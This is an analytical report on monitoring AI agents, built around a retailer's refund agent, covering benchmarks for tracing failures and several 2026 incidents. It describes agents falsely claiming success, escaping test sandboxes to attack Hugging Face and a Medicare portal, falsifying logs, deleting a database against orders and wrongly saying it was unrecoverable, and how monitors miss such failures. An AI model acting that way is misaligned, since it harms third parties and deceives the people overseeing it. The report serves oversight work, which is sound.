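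An agent's report of its own success is also unreliable. In the desktop tasks, the agent claimed success at the end of 64 of the 71 failed runs and never used its option to report failure. In one run it wrote, "At this point, I should declare the task as infeasible", and then marked the task as done. Kumar and colleagues found no evidence of strategic deception.

An agent's written reasoning can still help identify failing runs. Phrases such as "not working" or "going in circles" appeared in 83% of failed runs and 45% of successful ones, partly because failed runs were 2.4 times as long. A retailer that reviewed every run containing such a phrase would have far too many alerts, but it could use the phrases as one signal among several.

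### Permitted steps that together break a policy

An agent can also follow every rule and still produce a result that the rules were meant to prevent. Leslie Joseph, an analyst at the research company Forrester, proposes five tests for this in Forrester's *Does Your ‘Agent Governance’ End Up Governing Everything But The Agent Itself?*:

- an agent with a limit of $1,000 per payment pays $5,000 in five parts,
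- an agent that may look up single customer records compiles 200 of them into a database,
- five agents that may each contact a customer once a day all contact the same person,
- an agent asks a manager to approve a supplier but leaves out a lawsuit and a failed audit,
- an agent told to find the cheapest suitable service recommends one that costs 40% more because it is quicker to set up.

Checking each step separately would miss all five. For the five messages, even a full trace of each run would look normal, because the breach appears only when someone joins the traces by customer.

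Joseph argues that most enterprises govern the systems around their agents and not the agents themselves. They limit credentials, log tool calls and send risky actions to a person, but they designed these controls for software that follows instructions, whereas an agent works out its steps as it goes. A company that bought its agent from a vendor may not see the agent's plan or its reasoning.

Some vendors check an agent's plan before it acts, which works only if the agent then keeps to the plan. Others have their own software make the plan and leave the agent to carry it out. Joseph objects that this removes the ability that made the agent worth buying.

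The opposing view is that an organisation can limit harm without knowing an agent's reasons. Forrester's *The No Regrets AI Investment Agenda* states that "an agent can only act through the authority it has been granted". The safe design in the risk assessment, which restricts the refund agent's account to the claimant's file, works even if nobody knows why the agent tried to open another file. Forrester's *Announcing Our Evaluation Of The Agent Control Plane Market* also recommends keeping oversight outside the agent's operation, so that the oversight still works when the agent behaves unpredictably.

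This reply also covers the first three of Joseph's tests, which need only a running total of money paid per invoice, records opened per day, or messages sent per customer. Joseph acknowledges that allowing only one payment per invoice would stop the split payment without any understanding of the agent's plan. A similar limit of one refund per order would block a legitimate refund when a customer returns two items from the same order on different days. The retailer could instead add up the refunds on each order and send the case to staff when the total passes £200.

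The supplier test is harder, but the manager could receive the audit and legal records from the company's files instead of from the agent. A trace that included the documents would also show whether the agent had read about the lawsuit before leaving it out. Only the last test clearly requires somebody to judge whether the result still serves its original purpose.

Permissions have limits too. NIST warns that even a tightly restricted agent may exploit a software weakness or find forgotten credentials that give it wider access. Permissions also can't stop an agent from wrongly refusing a claim, because refusing claims is part of its job. Joseph is therefore right that controlling an agent's access does not control what it does with that access. But knowing the agent's reasons would not necessarily solve that problem either, as the case of the courier's wrong date shows.

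## How monitors and human reviewers perform in controlled tests

A retailer that wants software to read its agent's traces will find many products but few published tests of them. The review by Naveed and colleagues includes 78 sources on monitoring methods or tools. Of these, 24 report an offline or controlled test, nine report a test in live use, and 45 have no formal evaluation.

### How the review counted tests

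The researchers searched four academic databases, a preprint server and Google, which returned 7,186 results. They screened these by title and summary, then read the most promising in full and kept 60. They found another 34 by following citations to and from those 60, for a total of 94.

Most of the untested claims come from product websites and other material outside academic publishing. Among sources that present a method or tool, 42 of the 54 non-academic ones offer no evaluation, compared with three of the 24 academic ones. Eight of the nine live tests also appear in academic publications.

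The evidence is thinnest for generative AI, which includes chatbots and agents. Of the 50 sources that cover it, 33 are websites for monitoring tools. Coralogix, for example, claims that more than 4,000 teams use its product, and Superwise claims to have monitored more than 10 billion model outputs. Even if both numbers are true, a tool could process 10 billion outputs and miss most of the errors in them. Sentry claims 20–30% faster incident resolution, which is more relevant, but without a formal evaluation a buyer can't tell how much of the gain came from the tool.

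The review's rules also affect the count. The researchers included only methods that practitioners had built or used, and excluded those with no evidence beyond benchmarks, which are fixed collections of cases with known answers. The 45 therefore do not represent all research on monitoring, much of which consists of benchmark tests. The researchers also read only Google's first 200 results, left out websites whose terms restrict research, and did not check whether the sources' claims were true.

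Tracing a fault to its origin is the problem raised most often in the 94 sources, but few of the methods help with it. Benchmarks of agent traces test this task directly.

### Finding the step that went wrong

In these tests, an AI grader reads the trace of a failed run and tries to identify the step that caused the failure. The researchers then compare its answer with the step that people marked.

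In *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025) built Who&When, a collection of failure logs from 127 multi-agent systems. Their best method identified the responsible agent in 53.5% of cases but the decisive step in only 14.2%, and some methods did worse than random guessing. Another benchmark, *TRAIL* (2025), marks every error in a trace instead of one decisive step. It contains 148 traces with 841 errors, according to Madvil, Dym and colleagues (2026) in *Holistic Evaluation and Failure Diagnosis of AI Agents*. When the best model of 2025 reported an error, it located the error correctly 54.6% of the time on research tasks and 23.8% on software repairs.

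Newer models do better on Who&When. In *CatchBench*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026) tested 11 models on 126 of its failed runs. GPT-5.5 did best, identifying the decisive step in 45.2% of them. In separate tests, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5 scored between 45.2% and 50.0%. Random guessing scored 11.9%. Naagarajan and Streif cite 2025 results of 25.5% on one of Who&When's two sets of runs and 8.8% on the other. These are probably a fairer comparison than the 14.2%, because one set is much harder. Even compared with the higher figure, accuracy has nearly doubled, but the newest models still miss the decisive step in about half of the runs.

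With 126 runs, a score of 45% has a margin of error of about nine percentage points, so a buyer can't tell from scores of 45% and 41% which of two graders is better. The 126 runs also exclude the harder set. *FALAT* (2026), a method that searches a trace by following the dependencies between steps, found the right step in 46.0% of runs in the easier set and 29.1% in the harder one.

Two newer benchmarks use different runs. *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (Rahman, Kim and colleagues, 2026) covers 1,423 runs of agents that repaired software, operated computers or analysed scientific data. People labelled each step as correct or incorrect and marked the first mistake, which six leading models then tried to find. *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) contains 220 failed runs labelled by experts, and gives the graders the full trace, including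 the instructions and messages each agent had received.

| Test | Failed runs | Right agent or component | Right step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues, best methods in 2025 | 184 | 53.5% | 14.2% |
| Zhao and colleagues, newest models on the easier set | 126 | not given | 45.2–50.0% |
| Chen and colleagues, full traces | 220 | 65.9% | 30.3% |
| Rahman and colleagues, software repair | 306 | not given | 26.8% |
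| Rahman and colleagues, computer use | 541 | not given | 32.3% |

Graders name the right agent far more often than the right step, partly because there are fewer agents to choose from. In *Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?* (2026), an older model, GPT-4o, named the right agent in about 60% of the harder Who&When runs but the right step in only 7%. It often blamed the right agent for the wrong reason. A vendor could therefore advertise 60% accuracy for a tool that rarely finds the step an engineer needs to fix.

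The scores are also hard to compare because researchers define the responsible step differently. Suppose the refund agent fetches the wrong order at step two, then fails at step four to catch that the order number doesn't match the claim, which is what step four is meant to check. Rahman and colleagues would mark step two, the first mistake, while Chen and colleagues would mark step four, the last point at which the run could have been saved. A grader that named step two would therefore be marked correct in the first test but not in the second.

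Rahman and colleagues found no turning point in about 43% of the runs that failed their task, because the failure had built up gradually. They left these runs out of their analysis of first mistakes. A tool that always blames one step for a failure would mislead an engineer about such runs.

### Noticing that a run has failed

Who&When contains only failed runs, so a grader knows from the start that something went wrong. A retailer with 10,000 runs a month first has to find the ones that failed.

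Rahman and colleagues found that graders were better at judging whether a run had failed than at finding the first mistake, but all six were biased. Some flagged too many correct runs, and others missed too many failures. False flags would waste the time of a retailer's reviewers, while missed failures might lead the retailer to conclude that its agent was doing well.

In *CatchBench*, Zhao and colleagues also tested simpler monitors that use features such as the length of a run and the links between its steps. They scored each monitor by how often it rated a randomly chosen failed run as more suspicious than a randomly chosen successful one. Random guessing would score 50%. On 376 software runs, the best stable monitors scored about 82%. On 660 runs in which agents dealt with simulated customers, a task much closer to a refund desk's, the best scored only 66.5%.

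The score on software was high because failed runs in that collection tended to be shorter, so a monitor could do well by measuring length. A monitor based on length and simple counts still scored 79% when given only the first quarter of each run. However, the researchers could cut each run at exactly a quarter only because they knew its full length. During a live run, nobody knows whether the first four steps are a quarter of the run or all of it, so this score does not show that the monitor could raise an early alarm.

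Human reviewers and automated monitors cannot reliably detect a failed run by reading only the end of its trace. In 84% of the failed software and computer-use runs that Rahman and colleagues studied, the last step looked correct. Unless an error message appeared, the agents themselves noticed their first mistake in only about one run in seven.

Some runs that passed their final test had done serious damage. One agent ran out of disk space and deleted the largest folder it could find, which held the only copy of a long experiment. Across the whole collection, the researchers identified 65 unsafe actions that the tasks did not require, three quarters of them irreversible. A simple keyword search missed 77% of the 65. The exact count is uncertain because two AI graders made the final judgements and disagreed more about these actions than about other questions. Even so, the result suggests that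 organisations that look for dangerous actions with a list of forbidden words could miss many of them.

### What makes graders more accurate

Graders do better with more complete traces. When Chen and colleagues removed the agents' inputs and the description of the system, the share of correctly identified steps fell from 30% to 17%. They also examined Who&When, which records only what the agents wrote, and judged that at least 21% of its failures could not be reliably traced from those records. Even a perfect grader would have to guess in these cases. If a retailer can choose what its vendor records, it should therefore ask for inputs as well as outputs before paying for a better grader.

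Chen and colleagues let a grader restart the system from a suspected step and see what happened, which raised step accuracy slightly, from 30.3% to 33.3%. Doing this with a refund agent would require a copy of the system that cannot pay real customers.

Madvil and colleagues claim a much larger gain from dividing up the work. When they gave GPT-5.4 whole traces from TRAIL, 29% of the errors it reported on research tasks were in the right place, and 7% on software repairs. When they had the same model judge each operation separately and added checks on the run as a whole, these figures rose to 82% and 86%. They conclude that the grading method, not the model, limits accuracy.

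That conclusion needs independent support, because the researchers work for Deepchecks, a company that makes evaluation tools, and tested their own product. Their measure, the share of reported errors that are in the right place, also doesn't penalise a grader for errors it fails to report. Dividing the work does solve the problem of traces that are too long to read in one go. Between 23% and 29% of the software traces were too long for the newer models, and the researchers had to leave them out of those models' scores.

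Training on labelled examples also seems to work. Rahman and colleagues trained Scout, a small model with 4 billion parameters, on runs in which people had labelled every step. It located the first mistake in a run more accurately than much larger general models, including on scientific tasks that were not in its training data. When Scout chose the best of several attempts at the same task, the success rate rose from 81.8% to 90.2% on computer tasks, but only from 75.6% to 78.0% on software repairs.

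A retailer could use Scout's method of choosing between attempts only for work that an agent can repeat before anything takes effect. An agent can draft five replies to a customer and send the best one, but it can't do the same with refunds, because each refund takes effect once it is paid. Training a similar grader would also take a lot of labelled data. Scout learned from about 1,900 runs. If one run in 100 fails, the retailer's staff would have to check about 95,000 random runs to find 950 failures, half that number.

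### When a test gives away the answer

Natural failures are scarce and slow to label, so researchers often plant errors in runs. They then know where each error is, but planting it can leave traces that a grader can detect without understanding the task.

*Auditing Failure Attribution* (2026) reports that, in a collection of 311 runs, the agent's recorded reasoning stopped at the step that researchers had altered to plant an error. A grader could therefore find the error by looking for where the reasoning ends. A real refund agent that misreads a message, however, would carry on reasoning as usual.

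In *CatchBench*, Zhao and colleagues found a similar problem in a test of whether software can identify permissions an agent does not need. In one of the six sources of test cases, the permission the agent needed always came first in the list. A rule that flagged every permission except the first found all 510 unnecessary ones with no false alarms, although it did not use any information about what the permissions allowed.

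An AI grader also did well on that source, scoring 0.99 out of 1. It scored 0.97 where researchers had planted unnecessary permissions, but only 0.36 to 0.74 on three sources where other AI models had decided which permissions were unnecessary. Those models may have mislabelled some permissions, which would unfairly lower the grader's scores. Still, the gap is large enough to give buyers reason to be suspicious of any tool tested only on planted errors.

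The researchers also planted faults in real traces. After a simple check for signs of editing found one type of fault perfectly, they decided not to count results on any of the planted faults as evidence.

The location of natural errors can also be guessed if they tend to occur in the same place. If the first step causes 30% of failures, a grader that always picks the first step scores 30% without reading anything. Naagarajan and Streif therefore measure how much a monitor improves on a guess based on position alone. This comparison matters less for the runs Rahman and colleagues collected, because the first mistakes were spread widely across steps.

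### How well people find the same errors

People provide the answers in most of these benchmarks, so the tests also contain some evidence about human reviewers. In the study by Rahman and colleagues, two people read each run separately and looked for the first mistake. The researchers measured their agreement with Cohen's kappa, which allows for the fact that two people will sometimes agree by luck:

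kappa = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) ÷ (1 − agreement expected by chance)

Kappa between the two people was 0.77 for whether a run contained a mistake and 0.73 for which step contained it. Observed agreement can't be lower than kappa, so they chose the same step in at least 73% of cases. The best AI grader agreed with the final human answer in fewer than a third of failed runs. Chen and colleagues used a related measure and found agreement of 0.72 on the responsible component and 0.64 on the step.

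This suggests careful people are still much better than general AI models at finding where a long run went wrong. It does not show how often those people are right, because their own answers are the standard, and two people can make the same mistake. They also worked in good conditions. They had a written definition of an error and software designed for the job, and they knew their task was to find mistakes. A third person settled disagreements, and the researchers discarded the few runs that remained in dispute, which were probably among the hardest.

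People can be inconsistent even under such conditions. Madvil and colleagues describe a trace in TRAIL in which an agent repeatedly called a tool with badly formed instructions. Annotators attributed the error to the tool's response at two steps and to the model's output at the next, although the fault was the same. Madvil and colleagues also found overlapping error categories and explanations that contradicted the text they referred to. An AI grader can lose points for a reasonable answer that disagrees with such a label.

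Careful reading is too slow for routine use. The collection by Rahman and colleagues contains 44,341 steps, and the refund agent, with four steps per run, takes about 40,000 a month. At 30 seconds a step, reading the agent's monthly steps once would take 333 hours, roughly a month's work for two full-time employees.

### People who decide with an AI recommendation in front of them

Finding errors in a finished trace differs from approving a £220 refund with the agent's recommendation on the screen, where the reviewer may simply accept the recommendation, a tendency known as automation bias. Vadlamani and colleagues argue that an audit should examine how people understand, trust and respond to a system's advice, but say there are no good benchmarks for this.

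The literature on monitoring tools contains little evidence of how well reviewers perform with them. Only two of the 78 sources in the review by Naveed and colleagues tested their method in a user study. When researchers did involve users in an evaluation, they relied mainly on users' feedback. Such feedback doesn't show whether a tool improves decisions, because a reviewer may like a clear dashboard and still approve the same wrong refunds as before.

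A retailer can run a small experiment of its own by mixing, say, 50 past decisions that turned out to be wrong with 150 correct ones. Staff see the agent's recommendation for half of the cases, chosen at random, and decide the other half without it. If they catch 20 of 25 errors without the recommendation but only 12 of 25 with it, the recommendation is probably making them miss errors, since chance alone would seldom produce so large a gap. The retailer could then ask staff to record their own decision before they see the agent's, and repeat the test with new cases to see whether this helps.

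Such a test will probably make the reviewers look better than they are. A quarter of the test decisions are wrong, compared with one in a hundred in normal work, and staff who know about the test will look harder for errors. The retailer could instead put errors from earlier decisions into the normal queue, unmarked, after telling staff that it does this from time to time. If a reviewer checks 400 decisions a month and one in 100 is a planted error, collecting about 48 results would take a year. This is slow, but it measures her attention during normal work.

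### From the test to the refund desk

Failures are far more common in the benchmarks than at the retailer's refund desk. In the collection by Rahman and colleagues, about half of the software runs and three quarters of the computer-use runs failed. A grader's precision would therefore be much lower on the retailer's runs.

The researchers also had better information about outcomes. Chen and colleagues usually gave the grader the correct answer to the task, and step accuracy fell from 30.3% to 26.1% without it. A retailer often doesn't know the correct answer and may be using the grader to find it. Failed tests and error messages also often lead software agents to correct mistakes they had missed, but the refund agent gets no error message when it refuses a valid claim.

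Test traces are usually cleaner than a company's records. Rahman and colleagues left out runs with missing or malformed steps, while a retailer may have to combine records from a vendor, a courier and its own database. Length is less of a problem for the refund agent, which takes only four steps. The test runs averaged around 30, and graders did worse on longer ones. Graders' scores on the refund agent's traces would not be comparable with the test scores, because a random guess among four steps is right a quarter of the time. Length is a bigger problem for a company whose agents work for hours on one task, because their traces are longer than most of those in the tests.

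Some AI models also behave differently when they detect testing or monitoring.

Rahman and colleagues count a step as a mistake only if it was wrong given the evidence the agent had at the time, so even a grader with a perfect score on their test would miss the courier's wrong delivery date.

A grader that is usually wrong about single runs can still be useful when many failures have the same cause. Suppose the retailer extends the agent's task to 20 steps, and staff confirm 50 wrong refusals, all because the agent opened an outdated returns policy at step six. A grader that finds the right step 30% of the time would pick step six in about 15 runs. If its 35 wrong answers were spread evenly over the other 19 steps, each would get about two, and step six would stand out. But if the grader tended to pick the final step whenever it could not identify the cause, that step could get all 35, and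 the engineers would investigate the wrong step first. The retailer can check for this beforehand by testing the grader on failures whose causes staff already know.

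## What monitoring caught and missed in real use

Unlike controlled tests, investigations of real incidents show what the organisation had recorded, who noticed the failure, how long that took, and what would have revealed it sooner. Three of the best-documented incidents of 2026 happened while AI developers were testing their own models, so they are only partly comparable with everyday uses such as handling refunds.

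### The attack on Hugging Face

Hugging Face runs a platform where people share AI models and datasets. Between 11 and 13 July 2026, AI agents broke into part of its systems, took credentials and copied private code. The agents belonged to OpenAI, which was measuring how well its models could attack software. OpenAI had meant to keep them off the internet, but some reached it and looked for ways to pass their test.

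Hugging Face noticed the attack first. According to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), a language model sorts the company's security records, and a combination of signals pointed to an intrusion. The company published this account on Thursday 16 July and wrote that it had detected the attack earlier that week. The attack began on a Saturday, so staff probably took about two days or more to detect it. Hugging Face has since changed its alerts so that a serious one reaches someone within minutes on any day of the week, which suggests that no alert reached staff that quickly on the weekend of the attack.

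The company had recorded more than 17,000 of the attackers' actions. It used AI to reconstruct the sequence in hours instead of days, but the first commercial models it tried refused to help because the records were full of attack commands. Staff switched to a model they could run on their own servers. An organisation that plans to investigate incidents with AI should test in advance whether its chosen model will analyse such records.

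OpenAI took longer to discover that its own agents were responsible, although it had earlier warnings. Its technical report, published in August, describes four occasions when staff or monitoring tools detected something wrong.

| Date | What OpenAI noticed | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| 26 May | A team saw an agent using an improvised message board, and agents reaching the internet against the rules | Agents went on using message boards in June |
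| 27 June | A monitoring tool flagged unusual network activity, which staff traced to a test of hacking skills | On-call staff advised that the test did not have to stop |
| 5 July | A shared software service had failed, and staff found that agents had taken control of it | Staff rebuilt the service, and hacking tests resumed on 7 July |
| 19 July | A monitoring tool flagged unusual activity in OpenAI's own systems | Staff stopped the tests and, on 20 July, linked the agents to Hugging Face |

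The last alert concerned separate activity inside OpenAI, not Hugging Face. While investigating, staff found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files and contacted the company, which had already replaced two of those credentials after the attack. Three days earlier, OpenAI had contacted Hugging Face as a worried customer to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data.

OpenAI made the connection nine days after the attack began and 23 days after the alert of 27 June. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed several warning signs and failed to act on them. OpenAI says only that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response". The events of 27 June support Axios' account, since staff had found both the right test and the message board but let the test continue. In their defence, a test of hacking skills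 is supposed to produce alarming network activity, so an alert from one is hard to interpret. The leaders of incident response also did not yet understand what the message board meant.

OpenAI claims that its current monitoring of models' written reasoning would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. That may well be true, but OpenAI improved this monitoring after learning what had happened and does not give a false alarm rate. Earlier alerts had also reached staff without stopping the agents.

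OpenAI's new rule for responding to alerts may matter more. Its teams are expected to pause an activity if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that a serious alert is false. On 27 June, the test continued unless somebody decided to stop it. The new rule would disrupt a retailer whose monitor produces 209 alerts a month, because the refund agent might stop about seven times a day. It could work if the retailer applied it only to a few serious alerts, such as the agent opening a stranger's file.

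### What a thousand traces could not settle

METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, investigated the agents' behaviour with a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. Three people spent six days in total at OpenAI. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another, exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of the agents joined the attack.

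The investigators had about 1,300 traces that included the agents' written reasoning, far more than most deployers could expect to have, but some messages and actions were missing. They also had too much material to read themselves, so they left much of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable.

The agents had also looked for ways to falsify their own records, and METR judged that about 7% of the traces it evaluated contained false entries, all on a small scale. However, OpenAI writes that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs that its graders and monitors ultimately see. These statements are hard to reconcile unless they refer to different records or attempts. An organisation can protect itself by keeping at least one record that the agent cannot write to, such as the payment system's own log for the refund agent.

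The investigators also differ somewhat on why the agents attacked. Hugging Face's later timeline, quoted in Schneier's *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (2026), describes the intrusion as an attempt to cheat in the test. OpenAI similarly concluded that the agents were looking for solutions online. METR agrees that they wanted to cheat, but found that they seemed mainly interested in how the automatic scorer worked, and less in stealing the answers. The difference matters for prevention because moving the answers somewhere safer would not stop agents that wanted to study the scorer.

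### The Medicare statistics portal

During an internal test in June 2026, an OpenAI agent looking for information about public medical spending came to a website with statistics on Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI AI Agent Breaches Australia's Medicare Portal, Accesses Non-Public Files* reports that the agent worked around the site's access controls, opened non-public files and wrote files to an internal server. OpenAI and the Australian government say they have no evidence that the agent reached patients' records. SBS News' *OpenAI agent hacked Medicare, Albanese reveals* (2026) quotes Prime Minister Anthony Albanese, who said more cautiously that this was the belief "at this stage".

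OpenAI discovered the access in August, during a review of its agents' activity begun partly because of Hugging Face. It told the Australian government on 10 September, ten to fifteen weeks after the event. The government had not noticed the breach itself, and according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026), Albanese said the investigation would also examine why government systems had failed to detect it.

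OpenAI evidently kept some record of the June test, because its staff could still find the access in August. Reading that record sooner would have shortened the delay. A simple rule might have been enough for the government to detect the access. Visitors to a public statistics site have no reason to open a non-public file, so even one such access could trigger an alert, if the site logs it.

ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’* reports that OpenAI attributed the gap between discovery and notification to "validating and investigating the facts", and that it then emailed a public mailbox instead of contacting the government directly. Checking the facts first is reasonable, but the gap was at least ten days.

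The Australian side was also slow. Services Australia, the agency that administers Medicare, reported the breach to the national cybersecurity centre five days after OpenAI's email. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) describes emails and texts that reveal delays and worries in Canberra. Slow reporting was a problem before AI agents existed. iTnews' *Services Australia may get powers to rein in data breach exposure* describes an audit of 165 data breaches that the agency reported to the privacy regulator from 2018–19 to 2024–25. The agency had known about 117 of them for at least 50 days before reporting them.

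### Three breaches that nobody had read about

On 23 July, after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack, Anthropic began searching the records of its own hacking tests and stopped all such tests. By the next day, it had found that its models had broken into the real systems of three organisations. The earliest incidents dated from April. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) states that the two organisations it had reached by 30 July had not noticed anything.

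The evidence had been in Anthropic's records for roughly three months or more, and staff found it within two days of starting to look. The incidents involved six of the 141,006 runs they reviewed, or about one in 23,500. A random sample of 200 runs would have had less than a 1% chance of including any of the six. To find such rare failures, an organisation has to search all its records for a specific sign, which in this case was contact with the internet.

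The tests ran in an environment operated by an outside company, Irregular. Because of a misunderstanding between the two companies, the machines could reach the internet without either company knowing. The models had also been told that they had no internet access, so at first they mistook real companies for part of the exercise. Like the refund agent with its wrong delivery date, they reasoned from a false fact they had been given.

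In all four runs that affected one of the organisations, the model eventually recognised in its written reasoning that it was attacking a real system, but carried on. A monitor that read the reasoning as it appeared could have alerted staff at that point, though the attack had already begun.

Anthropic says that checking every route to the internet before the tests and monitoring the logs during them would have helped. The first check is cheaper and could have prevented the incidents. A retailer can do something similar before launch by trying to open an unrelated customer's file through the refund agent's account, instead of relying on the vendor's assurance that the account is restricted.

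### How far these tests resemble business use

The tests differed from ordinary business use in ways that made trouble more likely. OpenAI ran the Hugging Face tests without the filters, standing instructions and automatic reviews of risky actions that it uses in its products. The model behind most of the attack was a research model that OpenAI had trained to be persistent and never intended to release. Its task was to break into software, not to read claims as a refund agent does.

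OpenAI later measured some of this difference. In preliminary experiments, a model given the instructions and software from OpenAI's coding product interfered with systems outside its task at less than 1% of the rate in the test set-up. OpenAI was testing its own product, so the result needs independent confirmation, but it suggests that the number of agents that joined the attack is a poor guide to how often a customer's agent would do something similar.

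Some of the conditions also occur in ordinary companies. No OpenAI model had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks in the test, and those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. Companies also give agents tasks they can't complete. For example, a customer may ask for a refund on an order that is missing from the database, and a persistent agent with wide permissions might search for it in places it should not. The Medicare case is even closer to ordinary work, since employees look up public statistics every day, although it was also an internal test.

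The oversight failures are the most similar to those seen in business use. Staff received an alert and let the activity continue, records went unread for months, and two companies misunderstood what their systems were connected to. Such failures don't require an advanced model, and regulators and practitioners have described the same weaknesses in banks and other firms whose AI does much simpler work.

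### An agent that deleted a company's data

In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, who founded SaaStr, a business community for software companies, was building an application with an AI agent from Replit. He had told the agent not to make any more changes, but it deleted the application's live database, which held records on about 1,200 executives and a similar number of companies.

Lemkin discovered the loss himself. When he questioned the agent, it acknowledged the deletion and told him he could not restore the data. He tried the restore function anyway, and it worked. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, publicly confirmed that the agent had deleted the data and called this unacceptable. Replit then began separating its customers' live databases from the ones their agents use during development.

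Most of the public account comes from Lemkin's posts, which include the agent's explanations of what it did. The deletion is well established because Lemkin and Replit agree that it happened, and the recovery is well established because the data came back. The agent's stated reasons are much weaker evidence, particularly because it was wrong about the recovery.

Faster monitoring would have helped little, because an agent can delete a database in seconds. A monitor that checked every minute would have reported the loss only after the data was gone. Denying the agent permission to delete the database would have prevented the loss, and a working backup makes such a loss recoverable. A retailer can test its backup by restoring its order database to a spare machine a few times a year, rather than relying on the agent to say whether the data can be restored.

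### A warning system that missed most patients

Hundreds of US hospitals used a model from Epic, a supplier of patient-record software, to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients* (Wong and colleagues, 2021) compared the model's scores with what happened to patients at the University of Michigan's hospital between December 2018 and October 2019.

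Epic had reported that its sepsis model would give a patient with sepsis a higher score than one without it 76% to 83% of the time. In Michigan, it did so 63% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. Of 38,455 hospital stays, 2,552 involved sepsis. The model raised an alert in 843 of these and missed the other 1,709, or 67%. It also raised an alert in about 6,100 stays without sepsis.

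About one alert in eight was correct. If doctors had picked patients at random, about one in 15 would have had sepsis, so the alerts were less than twice as good as chance. Many correct alerts came too late to be useful or were for patients whom doctors were already treating. Only 183 of the 2,552 cases involved both an alert and a patient who had not received antibiotics in good time.

The hospital's computers had recorded both the scores and the outcomes, but somebody had to compare them. The study appeared in June 2021, about 20 months after its last patients were admitted. A much smaller check would have revealed the problem. With about 240 sepsis cases a month, the hospital could have estimated from one month's data that the model caught between 27% and 39% of them. Ordinary software monitoring would not have shown this, because the model was producing scores as usual.

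Epic objected that the researchers had not allowed for the tuning that hospitals are supposed to do before they use the model. The objection is fair as to how well the model could work, but the need for tuning also means that hospitals could not rely on Epic's published accuracy instead of checking the model locally. In 2022 Epic released a revised version and advised hospitals to train it on their own patients' data before using it. The Michigan figures describe the old version, so they don't measure how well the current one works.

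### Measurements of agents in use

Incidents start from a failure, whereas measurements of everyday use also cover the runs in which nothing went wrong. The largest published measurement is Anthropic's 2026 study of agent autonomy, which also shows how people supervise Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. New users let the agent act without approving each step in about 20% of sessions, and experienced users in more than 40%. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of its turns compared with 5%. (A turn is the work an agent does between two messages from the user.)

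Anthropic thinks people stop approving every action and instead watch the agent, stepping in when necessary. That is plausible, and it would make the fall in approvals less worrying. Experienced users may also give the agent harder tasks, which would require more interruptions however closely they watched. The study did not compare interruptions with errors, so we cannot tell from it how many mistakes users caught.

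Anthropic's search of its hacking tests comes closer to giving a failure rate because it counted both failures and runs. The rate of one run in 23,500 is best read as a minimum, since the search may have missed some failures. It applies to Claude models doing hacking exercises in runs where they could have reached the internet, so it is not a suitable figure for a retailer's risk assessment of refunds.

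### When monitoring limited the harm

The clearest example of routine monitoring that limited harm comes from one of Anthropic's incidents. A model published a malicious software package on PyPI, a public library of Python software. PyPI's security systems removed it automatically after about an hour, without anyone there needing to know that an AI model had written it. By then, 15 real systems had downloaded and run the package, and the model used credentials from one of them to get further into a security company's systems.

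Hugging Face's detection also helped, though probably less than it first appears. It let the company replace stolen credentials, fix the weaknesses and rebuild the affected machines. But METR found that many of the agents' runs had ended on 12 July and that activity on the main message board had dropped sharply by the end of 13 July, so the attack may have been dying down for reasons unrelated to Hugging Face's response. The company's public account did help OpenAI and Anthropic find other failures.

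On 5 July, OpenAI staff noticed a fault, found that agents had caused it and took the service offline. They told the service's supplier about the weakness the next day. This response would have counted as a success if nothing else had happened, and outsiders would probably never have heard of the incident without the attack on Hugging Face a week later.

### What incident reports leave out

An incident becomes public only if somebody detects and discloses it. Suppose two retailers each disclose half of the serious failures they detect in their AI agents. The first has ten failures in a year and detects eight, so it discloses four. The second has 40 but detects only four, so it discloses two. The second retailer appears safer to the public, although it had four times as many failures.

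Disclosures also prompt other disclosures. Anthropic searched its records because of the Hugging Face case, and OpenAI found the Medicare access in a review begun partly for the same reason. If Hugging Face had not noticed the attack or had kept quiet about it, some of the others might still be unknown. The events took place between April and July, but the public learned of them between July and September. Much of that summer's increase in news reports came from companies checking old records, but someone counting the reports could easily mistake it for a sudden increase in how dangerous AI agents were.

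Incident databases have the same gaps because they depend largely on news coverage. OECD's *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026) is an entry in one such database, with an AI-generated summary. It is dated 1 September, although the incidents took place between April and July and Anthropic disclosed them on 30 July. An analyst who plotted incidents by entry date would place these at least a month late. Dramatic cases also attract more coverage than slow ones, so these databases are more likely to include a government website breached by an AI agent than 70 wrongly refused refunds a month.

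Such cases can show how a failure happens, but not how often. A retailer can learn from them that an agent with permission to delete a database might do so, and that the agent's output about whether the data can be recovered is unreliable, but not how likely its own agent is to delete one.

Many public accounts of failures are too thin even to explain how the failure happened. According to The Decoder, METR thinks an independent investigation should establish, among other things, which models were involved, which safeguards were active, how the agent's reasoning developed, and whether the planned remedies would address the cause. METR acknowledges that a full investigation could take weeks or months. Many of these questions have answers in the Hugging Face case because OpenAI gave outside researchers more than a thousand traces. Few companies would do that for an ordinary failure, and companies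 that don't keep traces would have none to share.
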